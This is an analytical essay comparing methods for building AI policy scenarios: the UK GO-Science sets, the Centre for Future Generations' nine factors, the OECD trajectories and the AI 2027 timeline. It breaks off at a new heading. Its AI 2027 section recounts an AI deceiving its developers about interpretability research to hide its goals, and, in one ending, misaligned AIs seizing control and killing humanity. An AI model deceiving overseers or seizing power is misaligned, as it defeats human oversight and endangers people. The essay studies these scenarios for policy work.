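# How policy writers build and compare scenarios of advanced AI

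## What an AI policy scenario is and what it is for

An AI policy scenario is a coherent account of how the future of artificial intelligence could unfold, given stated assumptions, and is meant to help people decide what to do. Governments, research institutes, AI companies and campaigners all produce them, some as sets of four or five contrasting futures and some as a single long story. A scenario need not come with a probability, unlike a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a date. Scenarios and forecasts lead to different answers to the same policy question, such as whether a government should prepare for mass job loss by 2030.

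A forecaster answers with numbers. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public how AI would affect the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but only a small fall in labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), about what demographic change would cause anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid progress", a scenario in which AI does years of research in days and can act with the independence of a chief executive. Even in that scenario, they expected participation to be 59.3% in 2030, against about 61.9% now, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. The median economist put unemployment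 at 5–6% in every scenario. Morningstar explains that it varies so little because most people who leave work would retire early or give up looking, and the official count of the unemployed excludes both groups.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, gives the other sort of answer. It describes five futures. In the mildest, AI progress slows and job losses stay within certain sectors and roles. In another, progress continues but labour markets adapt and many new roles appear. Two of the five have widespread displacement, and in one of those the profits from AI flow mostly overseas. The report does not estimate how likely each future is, so a minister cannot learn from it whether to expect mass job loss, but may notice that a plan to pay for benefits by taxing AI profits fails in a future where the profits are abroad.

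### The vocabulary

GO-Science's five futures are exploratory scenarios, which start from present uncertainties and describe where they could lead. A normative scenario describes a future its writers recommend and how the world could reach it. *AI 2040: Plan A* does this for an agreed slowdown of AI development. Writers of exploratory scenarios usually begin by looking for critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and that nobody can predict well. One example is whether AI will replace office workers or make them more productive.

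Every scenario that is relevant to a policy also needs a no-action baseline, the future the writer assumes if nobody adopts the policy. GO-Science leaves all UK government intervention out of its futures so that a department can add its own policy on AI and jobs and see what changes.

Framing is the choice of which risk or rivalry to put at the centre of a scenario, and in what words. The same AI system can appear in one story as a threat to accountants and in another as a weapon that a rival state may get first. These stories are likely to suggest different kinds of international coordination. Coordination here means any joint action by states on AI, from two governments agreeing to tell each other about serious AI incidents to fifty signing a binding treaty with inspectors.

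### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn developed the scenario method for nuclear strategy in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so he had no record to extrapolate from and wrote hypothetical cases instead. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), he laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could have very different outcomes, some much better than others. He did not assign probabilities to the paths or need them for his purpose.

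Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener explained why analysts should use scenarios in a 1967 text, now online as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They argued that writing a detailed story forces the analyst to deal with particulars he could skip in an abstract treatment. The story shows where events branch and which choices determine the direction they take. It also counters the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, and it provides artificial "case histories" where real ones are scarce. They conceded that a scenario may not help at all with the possibilities it leaves out, which is still an important limitation.

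Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, brought the idea into business. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits him and his colleague Edward Newland with shaping scenario planning at Shell. The company had been using a system that planned six years ahead and assumed the future would be more of the same. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They work while the world stays as it was, but fail at turning points, when a company most needs them. In one of his examples, from the summer of 1981, five prominent forecasters gave a median prediction that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack did not think better forecasters would solve this problem.

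The first scenarios did not help much either. In a French trial, Wack's team combined two uncertainties (how much natural gas there would be, and whether France would liberalise its oil market) into four futures, which produced only obvious and conflicting advice. A later set for Shell's top managers was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but the managers still could not act on it. The scenarios became more useful when the team separated what was predetermined from what was uncertain. Wack compared predetermined events to the effects of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, anyone can say which towns downstream will see the effects, and on roughly which day. In the oil market, the team found that Iran's reserves would run down relative to its output in every scenario. They concluded that Iran would stop expanding production and try to raise prices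 instead.

Shell's managers were therefore ready for the possibility of the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. This is the field's founding success story, but it calls for some caution because Wack tells most of it himself, a decade later, and nobody can say what Shell would have done without him.

### How far AI forecasts diverge

AI forecasters have Wack's problem, and they also disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and its human authors checked, collected estimates of when AI will reach or pass human level. Its central term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can.

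| Who | What they date | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of the top AI companies | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| AI researchers, in a 2023 survey | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Part of this spread comes from differences in question wording and definitions. The last two rows come from the same survey, in which a change in the question moved the answer by 69 years. The Metaculus criteria set a lower bar than most definitions of AGI. The survey is also old for this field. Its median had moved 13 years closer in a single year, so a repeat today would probably give earlier dates. The company leaders have products to sell and capital to raise, which may influence their forecasts.

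But some of the disagreement remains after all of these corrections. As Sarma and colleagues point out, people with similar training, in the same organisation, looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on a date would not settle the question about jobs either. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Some economists expect a similar lag for AI, while others think sufficiently capable systems would speed up their own adoption.

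Policy writers produce scenarios in sets because a government that planned for only one row of the table would be badly placed if another row turned out to be correct. GO-Science sorts its five futures by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, which covers most of the range without choosing one outcome.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

GO-Science argues for leaving likelihoods out because of deep uncertainty, in which people know neither the outcome nor the range of possible outcomes. Kahn illustrates this with dice in the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*. Someone betting on fair dice can work out the odds, but in the extreme case the observer does not know whether the dice are fair, how many there are, or what counts as winning, so there is no point in calculating odds.

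There is also a psychological argument against attaching probabilities to scenarios. Planners drift towards futures that are comfortable and seem probable, and Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring on them. If the worst scenario is labelled "10%", a busy official may feel free to stop reading.

GO-Science goes further, claiming that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by more data or calculation. This seems too strong for AI as a whole. Computing power and investment have grown regularly enough for Sarma and colleagues to rate both as robust signals, and Metaculus has a good record on short, well-specified questions. Deep uncertainty is a much better description of AI's social consequences in 2030 than of data-centre growth next year.

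The opposing view is that decisions need probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose that a scheme of retraining and benefits costs C to build in advance and would prevent harm worth L if mass job loss came. Building it pays, on average, when the probability p of mass job loss satisfies

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

With invented figures of £1 billion for C and £20 billion for L, the threshold is 5%. A government that sees those figures and declines to build is in effect betting that p is below 5%. The economists' 14% is the chance of rapid AI progress, not of mass job loss, so it can't be compared directly with that threshold. If rapid progress were the only route to mass job loss, the scheme would be worth building only if more than about 36% of rapid-progress scenarios led to it (0.05 / 0.14). The economists' central estimates for 2030 do not suggest a share that high, but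 their forecasts for later years range much more widely. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that, given rapid progress, their 10th-percentile forecast for participation in 2050 is below 45%.

Sarma and colleagues note that without some figure for p, a planner can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to a catastrophe that might happen.

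Defenders of scenarios reply that military planners do not wait for agreement on the odds of a war over Taiwan before they prepare for one. Planners pick cases that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. That is a reasonable reply, but calling a case plausible is already a rough judgement of its probability. The defenders have a stronger argument that a bare forecast is hard to use, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance. Forecasters recognise this problem. When Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, polled a small panel of experts on research priorities, the experts ranked how to make forecasts guide action near the top.

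Scenarios can be combined with probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute described several levels of AI progress, had economists put odds on each, and then asked them what a policy would achieve in a given scenario. The economists thought that job retraining would raise labour force participation by one percentage point in the rapid scenario, or roughly 2.76 million people. Kahn accepted that, outside the extreme case, polling people of good judgement for their subjective odds can be useful. Scenarios without probabilities are enough to find out how a policy might fail, but deciding how much to spend on fixing it requires an estimate of the odds.

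### Testing, preparing, persuading

People use AI scenarios for three purposes, and the purpose affects which futures they choose to write.

*AI Scenarios 2030* is meant to help officials across the British government test policies. GO-Science wrote it, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A team imagines an existing policy in each of the report's five futures and looks for those where the policy would stop working.

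Contingency planning starts from a bad case and asks what response should be ready if it happens. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is a guide to doing this for AI, with recommendations mainly for US executive agencies, Congress and the national security community. They want agencies to include very early AGI in their contingency planning and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Examples include an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. They do not want these signs to be automatic triggers, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once looked remarkable without much change in policy. In exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

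The third use is persuasion, which Kahn and Wiener also listed. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published on a public website in April 2025. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that larger versions of current systems, together with AI-assisted research, will soon produce AGI. *AI 2027* is also a forecast, and Kokotajlo has since moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

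Persuasive accounts of the future can also change it. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry then planned its schedule around his curve, and Moore came to see it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A widely read story about a race to build AGI could likewise lead the competitors to behave as it describes.

One document can serve more than one of these purposes, and readers cannot always tell which was the main aim. The aim matters because a good test needs futures in which the favoured policy fails, and an advocate of that policy has little reason to write them.

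## Building a set of contrasting futures from key uncertainties

A writer who invents a set of futures will probably choose ones that suit a policy they already favour. Analysts use morphological analysis to reduce this risk. They choose several factors, give each a few possible values, list every combination, and remove the combinations that contradict themselves. Two factors with two values each (AI progress is fast or slow, the best models are open or closed) give four combinations, and each additional two-value factor doubles the list. The method helps because the list includes futures nobody would otherwise have thought of, and someone has to give a reason for removing them.

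The UK government and a Brussels think tank have both built sets of AI futures this way, and both have published enough of their working for outsiders to check it. In both cases, the method looks mathematical but determines much less of the result than that suggests, and people decide the rest by judgement.

### Thirty-two combinations, thirteen survivors, five scenarios

British officials built their first set of scenarios in a hurry in 2023, to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how they did it. They identified 27 uncertain factors through desk research and workshops, such as how open source models would compare with closed ones and what the public would think of AI. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

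For each uncertainty, they wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, for example, the low extreme is AI that only responds when a person calls on it, and the high extreme is an early form of AGI that improves itself and can set its own goals. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5 = 32 combinations.

The officials then checked each pair of outcomes, looking for any that were implausible or incoherent together. Rejecting one of the 40 pairs removes 8 of the 32 combinations. Thirteen combinations survived the check. Rejecting four pairs would leave that many if each pair shared an outcome with the next, though the officials may have reached 13 differently.

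Experts voted on the 13 candidates that passed the consistency check to help pick five that were diverse and interesting. The check had left most of the choice open, since there are 1,287 ways to choose five items from 13. Finally, the writers restored the detail they had removed, so the published scores include values between the extremes.

| 2023 scenario | Open access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
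|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Every scenario with open access in this set scores 1 or 2 for safety, and every scenario with controlled access scores 4 or 5, although safe open systems and unsafe closed ones are both conceivable. A minister using these scenarios to decide whether to restrict open models could not have separated the effects of openness from those of poor safety.

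Cooperation never rises above 3 in the Government Office for Science's scenarios. The Office left out largely benign futures because the scenarios contain no new UK policy, and most of the experts it spoke to thought a good outcome would need government action. This reasoning doesn't quite follow, because other countries could cooperate even if the UK did nothing.

### The 2026 revision

For *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science kept the method and most of the uncertainties. The main change was to separate labour displacement from "use", so that the number of people using AI would no longer be mixed up with its effect on jobs. That made six uncertainties, which would give 64 combinations if each had two outcomes, or 15,625 if each had a five-point scale, which is far too many to vote on. The office says it combined the uncertainties using research and expert judgement, and the figures it gives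 for the narrowing (32, 13, 5) are those of 2023.

It also rewrote the ends of the scales. In both sets, a 1 marks the low end of what is plausible by 2030, but that low end is now higher for capability. In the new set, AI that scores 1 for capability is still much better than today's, and AI that scores 1 for adoption is still widely used. Some change was unavoidable because AI agents were already planning and carrying out long tasks by 2026, so the "call and response" AI at the bottom of the 2023 scale was out of date. As a result, a 3 in one set is not comparable with a 3 in the other.

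| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The new set is better structured than the old one. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share almost the same description of what AI can do, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so readers can compare the scenarios in each pair to see what matters besides the technology. In Augmented Growth, limited computing power, the law and social habits keep people involved in most tasks, while in Transformation Economy most firms use equally capable AI to automate many of the jobs that people could do remotely. The new set also no longer links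 openness with danger, because the leading system in Take-Off is both tightly held and out of control.

But Take-Off is the only scenario with very capable AI, and it also has the worst scores for security and cooperation. Readers therefore can't tell from the set how much of the trouble comes from the AI's ability and how much from the arms race around it. Similarly, GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it acknowledges that legal or cultural barriers could slow the spread of capable AI.

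Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes, and the office added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It is the first British scenario in either set to score above 3 for cooperation. Dangerous incidents have pushed allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, to agree on shared safety standards, though compliance is partial and suspicion of cheating is growing. The scenario still scores 5, the top of the scale, because that score requires far less than a treaty with inspectors. Nations only have to agree on standards while they continue to compete.

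The addition was sensible because a policy can fail by being expensive and unnecessary, and testing it against five bad futures would never reveal that. The addition was also a decision about what the set should contain, and a consistency check could not have produced it.

### Nine yes/no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, developed its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions on AI, 22 of which appear in its published lists. They kept nine that were roughly independent and sat in the middle of the chain of causes. They dropped public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan as too far upstream, because these mostly matter through their effects on other factors. They also dropped job loss as too far downstream, although GO-Science later gave it its own heading.

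Each of the nine remaining factors is a yes/no question about the world:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster.
- Guardrails are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers have a method of alignment (making AI systems share their developers' goals) that works even when people can no longer judge the AI's output.
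- The US has only a narrow lead over China.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
- Powerful open-weight models exist, meaning that anyone can download and run a model trained with more than 10^27 operations.
- The US and Chinese governments have both launched projects of over $10 billion to beat each other to a decisive advantage.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement restricting the most powerful AI models.

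These definitions are much more precise than the British scales. In 2030, people will be able to check whether most of them have been met, whereas two readers could easily disagree over whether the world had reached a 3 or a 4 for security. But yes/no answers don't capture degree or the order in which things happen.

Nine such questions give 2^9 = 512 combinations of answers. The team at the centre looked for pairs and triplets of answers that made a future inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, instead of reading through every combination. It lists four of these pairs and triplets.

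| Combination left out | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable alignment | Misalignment is less of a risk when AI is less capable |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead, and no international agreement | The first two cannot both hold unless countries coordinate development |
| Powerful open-weight models, and no large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy, and the list had to stay manageable |
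| Escalating US–China rivalry, and no automated AI research | AI would not become a national security priority |

The centre does not say how many combinations survive, but the number follows from these rules. Automated research appears in two of them, along with alignment and rivalry. If there is no automated research, only one of the four combinations of alignment and rivalry survives, and if there is, all four do, which makes 5 out of 8. The rule on open models leaves 3 combinations out of 4, and the rule on the front-runner leaves 7 out of 8. The question about office tasks is not in any rule, so both answers remain:

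5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210.

The four rules remove 302 combinations and leave 210. The team turned these into about ten stories by asking which differences mattered. If a US–China confrontation read much the same with or without open-weight models, they combined the two versions. The centre says it did not aim for a fixed number of scenarios, though it set a maximum of ten. It ended up with five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings.

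Even among the four rules, only the one about the front-runner comes close to excluding a logical contradiction. The rule on alignment removes a case because it seems unimportant. Read literally, that rule keeps a slow-progress future only if someone has solved alignment in it. The centre presumably meant that it stopped tracking alignment in slow-progress futures, which gives the same number of futures.

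The rule on rivalry is weaker. Governments could easily spend $10 billion each because they expect AI to automate research, years before it does. The rule seems plausible only because a list of yes/no answers doesn't record whether the spending or the automation came first.

Together, these two rules also skew the list toward fast progress. Automated AI research is present in half of the original 512 combinations, but in 168 of the remaining 210, or 80%. These are counts and not probabilities, but a team choosing stories from the remaining combinations will come across fast-progress worlds four times as often as slow ones.

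### The missing future with safe open models

The Centre for Future Generations leaves out the future in which open models are not misused, and this choice matters because open models are a live policy question. It argues that a government preparing for trouble learns more from the case where criminals use the models, and says it did not exclude the other case for being unlikely. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for contingency planning.

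This is a poor way to choose scenarios for testing a ban on open models. If every future with powerful open models also has large-scale misuse, a ban will look good in all of them, and the scenarios can't show its main drawback, which is losing the benefits of open models that would have done little harm. *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' public version of the scenarios, does cover part of the case against a ban. In its Big AI scenario, the US moves to restrict open models while a few companies consolidate control. One ending of its Plateau scenario describes a pleasant world of cheap, local, open AI, but the technology there has hit its limits and companies mainly release their older or smaller models. So the reader sees openness turn out well only when AI is not very powerful.

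The centre also miscoded this rule. The written version excludes open models *without* misuse, but the values printed beside it, "powerful open-weight models = 1, guardrails against misuse = 0", describe open models with failed guardrails, which the centre wanted to keep. The team evidently followed the written version, because one of the published endings has hackers exploiting an open model after a research collective breaks its safeguards.

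The definition of a narrow American lead has a similar problem. The centre's table of factors defines "narrow" as less than one year ahead of China, but its explanation of the exclusions defines it as at least one year ahead. The exclusion rule only makes sense with the first definition, because an American company that is a year ahead of every competitor is also a year ahead of China, so its country's lead can't be narrow. With the second definition, the two conditions are compatible, and the rule would exclude the most obvious version of American dominance.

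The two slips change which futures remain, so anyone who rebuilt the set from the printed rules could end up with the wrong ones. The total is still 210, because each rule still removes the same share of the list.

### Four speeds

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Their four trajectories differ mainly in whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They rate AI in each trajectory on nine indicators of ability, from language to handling physical objects, using a scale where 5 is roughly human level. If progress stalls, AI stays at its late-2024 scores of 2 and 3. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven indicators and 4 on the two that involve robots and physical work.

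They also extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. If progress stalls, this length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer, and if it accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster. The main trajectories assume that different abilities keep improving in roughly their present proportions. Eight variants, two for each trajectory, relax this assumption. They include Forgetful AI and Simple Robots.

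The paper usefully sets out evidence for and against its futures and pairs them with historical precedents. For example, its precedent for stalled progress is the speed of airliners, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. It uses the cost of DNA sequencing as the precedent for acceleration, because that cost fell faster and faster as new techniques arrived.

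This design shows clearly what AI might be able to do at different speeds of progress, and it is easy to explain to a minister. It can't show who will own the AI, whether states will cooperate or whether workers will lose their jobs. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would be the same future on the OECD's scale. Hobbs and colleagues do discuss regulation, investment and geopolitics, but mainly as influences on the speed of AI progress.

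A single scale also becomes outdated quickly. The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025, and in its stalled trajectory, the best AI of 2030 can finish software tasks that take a person four hours. GO-Science cites a measurement of about 12 hours for February 2026, so the OECD's lowest trajectory was already too low for software tasks when the paper came out that month. However, the measure covers only certain kinds of task, and progress could still plateau at a higher level.

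### Two axes and what they hide

The classic alternative is a grid, in which the planner picks two uncertainties, draws them as crossing axes and writes a story for each of the four corners. In France, Pierre Wack's team at Shell tried building scenarios from two uncertainties and got only obvious and conflicting advice. Grids remain popular, though, because people can remember them.

The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis to go beyond two axes, yet it introduces its five finished scenarios with two questions: whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control development. These questions form a grid with four corners, so at least two scenarios must share a corner and differ in some other way. The centre does tell readers that more factors lie behind the grid.

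A grid's weakness is that the writer still has to decide everything that isn't on an axis. Suppose the axes are speed and concentration, and the writer puts a treaty in the corner where progress is gradual and one actor dominates. Readers will tend to conclude that treaties belong with gradual progress and dominance, although nobody has argued that they do. With nine factors, readers can see that this is one combination among many.

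The choice of design therefore affects how a set of scenarios can cover international coordination. One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine questions is whether there is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries, so its list has to include futures with and without one. The two British sets score cooperation on a scale, but neither includes a scenario with the highest capability score and a cooperation score above 2. The OECD's trajectories don't include cooperation as a dimension.

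### Who the experts were

All of these teams relied on experts to correct their judgement, but they chose them differently. For the 2023 set, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 people from industry, academia and government. The Centre for Future Generations recruited 20, seeking specialities ranging from Chinese AI governance to biological risk. To stay independent of commercial interests, it excluded people with direct ties to industry. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and then had an OECD expert group review the result.

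Officials from the Treasury, the Ministry of Defence and other parts of government took part in workshops for the 2026 British set. The outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg, a senior figure at Google DeepMind, and the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek. The contributors' fields probably help explain why this set has a scale for labour displacement, while one based on interviews with computer scientists is about technical ability. The planned topics may also affect who contributes, since a team that already plans to write about jobs will invite people who study them.

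The Centre for Future Generations borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, normally anonymously, so that the most senior or confident person doesn't sway the rest. The centre kept the repeated feedback but also held online debates, which weakened some of that protection but produced arguments that changed the scenarios. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Some of the feedback suggested a long, tense standoff instead, so the centre wrote both endings.

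The OECD's experts mostly expected progress by 2030 to fall between the "slows" and "continues" trajectories, but they had little confidence in their predictions and all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The paper assigns no probabilities, but reporting which trajectories the experts leaned towards gives readers a rough sense of how likely they are.

Some people also contributed to more than one of these projects. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, and his OECD colleague Dexter Docherty both contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and Hobbs is among the outside experts thanked for the 2026 British set. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge advised both the centre and GO-Science, and the centre's group included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. Such overlap is to be expected in a small field, and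 these are sensible people to ask. But if three sets all present, say, US–China rivalry as central, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be from three groups who had never met.

In 2023 the British officials also commissioned research on what members of the public thought of the scenarios. Participants put safety ahead of capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. These findings are hard to interpret because the officials had shown them five futures chosen for being difficult.

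### Letting a computer choose

When experts vote on scenarios one at a time, they can choose ones that resemble each other. Two of the 2023 winners, Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI "Wild West", are both open, unsafe and uncooperative. The differences between their scores on the five scales add up to 5 points out of a possible 20, compared with 13 points for Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI Disappoints.

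A computer can treat the choice of futures as an optimisation problem. The analyst defines the distance between two futures, for example as the sum of their differences on each uncertainty, and the program searches for the set whose two closest members are as far apart as possible. With 13 candidates, it has to compare only 1,287 sets of five. The number of uncertainties limits how far apart the futures can be. With five two-way uncertainties, it is possible to find four futures that all differ from one another on at least three uncertainties, but impossible to find five. Six uncertainties are enough for a set of five, as long as the consistency check doesn't remove too many candidates.

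The same calculation can also be used to find gaps in a finished set of scenarios. Of the 32 extreme combinations in the 2023 method, the one furthest from all five published scenarios has low capability, open access, good safety, wide use and high cooperation. The officials deliberately left out benign futures like this one. Augmented Growth, which scores high on security, adoption and cooperation, partly fills the gap.

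For the 2026 set, three of the 64 extreme combinations tie for the largest distance. One makes no sense because it has mass job displacement caused by weak AI that has spread very little. The other two have very capable and dangerous AI, little adoption or job displacement, and states that cooperate, and they differ only in how open the technology is. That world could plausibly come about if governments saw how dangerous the systems were and agreed to hold them back. People who call for an international slowdown have roughly this in mind, but neither British set includes it.

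These results assume that the published scores are accurate and that every scale has the same weight, so a point of cooperation counts as much as a point of adoption. Someone who cared mostly about jobs would weight the scales differently and find different gaps. A program that looks for large distances also favours extreme futures over likely ones. It would rank the future with agreed restraint and the one with nonsensical job losses equally, so a person would still have to decide which was worth writing.

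## Writing one detailed timeline that branches

The other main method is to write a timeline from the present, describing one period in detail and then the next, and to revise it until it is coherent. The events of each period limit what can happen in the following one. A timeline has to explain step by step how the world of 2030 came about, which a set of contrasting futures can leave largely unexplained.

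Daniel Kokotajlo used this method in August 2021 for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that describes AI progress year by year. In an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he recalls that he had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, he correctly predicted models that reason step by step in writing, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. He also got many things wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who didn't notice the post's date could mistake it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. But Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, and a list of successes is weak evidence without a count of the failures.

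OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*.

### What went into AI 2027

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland said he wrote the first draft in early 2024. The team described the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and did it again.

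In the chapters on 2025 and 2026, computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores mostly keep improving at their recent rates. From 2027, the AIs in the story speed up AI research, and the team warns that its guesses from then on are much less grounded.

For the later chapters they relied partly on wargames, running about 25 tabletop exercises before publication. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, 8 to 14 people play governments and companies for four hours in a scenario that starts in April 2027. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply, and China has stolen a copy. The exercise starts there because the team regards April 2027 as the last point in its story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. More than 100 people also commented on drafts, including dozens of AI governance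 experts and dozens of technical experts.

The last input was a group of quantitative forecasts of computing power, security, the AIs' goals, the date of the superhuman coder, and the time from there to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task). The computing power figures more or less came first, and the story illustrates them. But Lifland told Filan that the team finished the timeline forecasts late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they changed little. The year in the title came mainly from Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began.

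### The branch point and the two endings

In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027. China steals its best model, and AIs take over AI research. Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying to them about interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model. They suspect it lied because the finished research could expose its real goals. The evidence leaks to the press.

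A committee of company leaders and officials then has to choose between carrying on and going back to a less capable model. This is the branch point, where the storyline splits into different endings. China is only a few months behind, the evidence is frightening but speculative, and the people voting would lose power by slowing down.

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI designs successors that share the AI's own goals, and the US government deploys them throughout the military and civil service. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that looks good to both governments, which don't know that the AIs are misaligned. By 2030 the AIs have enough robots that they no longer need people, and they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon.

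In the slowdown ending, the government pools computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to AIs whose written reasoning people can monitor. The company then builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials, who use their power in a way that is largely good for the world. China's AI is still misaligned, but it is weaker and settles for resources in deep space.

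The team wrote the race ending first and considers it more likely. Lifland told Filan that they added the other ending because they wanted to know what success would look like, and because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a slowdown that would work even if alignment took much longer than a few months, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable.

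Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown ending, which makes it hard to tell from the two endings how much slowing down helps. OpenBrain could also slow down for a few months and find that it isn't enough, and the value of the committee's decision depends heavily on how likely that is. The two endings also share everything before the vote, including the theft and the single dominant company. The tabletop exercises show how much else could vary. From the same start in April 2027, some games have ended with an AI that follows human intentions and others with a misaligned one. China invades Taiwan in some games, and a few end in a third world war.

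### What the team claimed about probability

The AI Futures Project called the scenario its best guess and said it aimed for predictive accuracy, but also described it as one of many possible futures. The team tried to write what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, but had to choose something for the details. For example, the AI in the story has one specific kind of goal, and Lifland recalls giving that kind of goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

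The title caused much of the confusion. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, or the mode. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, was later because AGI could still take decades. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was around 2031. The team added a note about this to the website in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The team also thought the jump from automated research engineering to AI that beats humans at everything could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story, where it takes most of 2027.

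AI Futures Project denies that it mixed prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and says it hopes the events in its scenario don't happen. It published its recommendations later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a wish list.

### The case for detail, and the arithmetic against it

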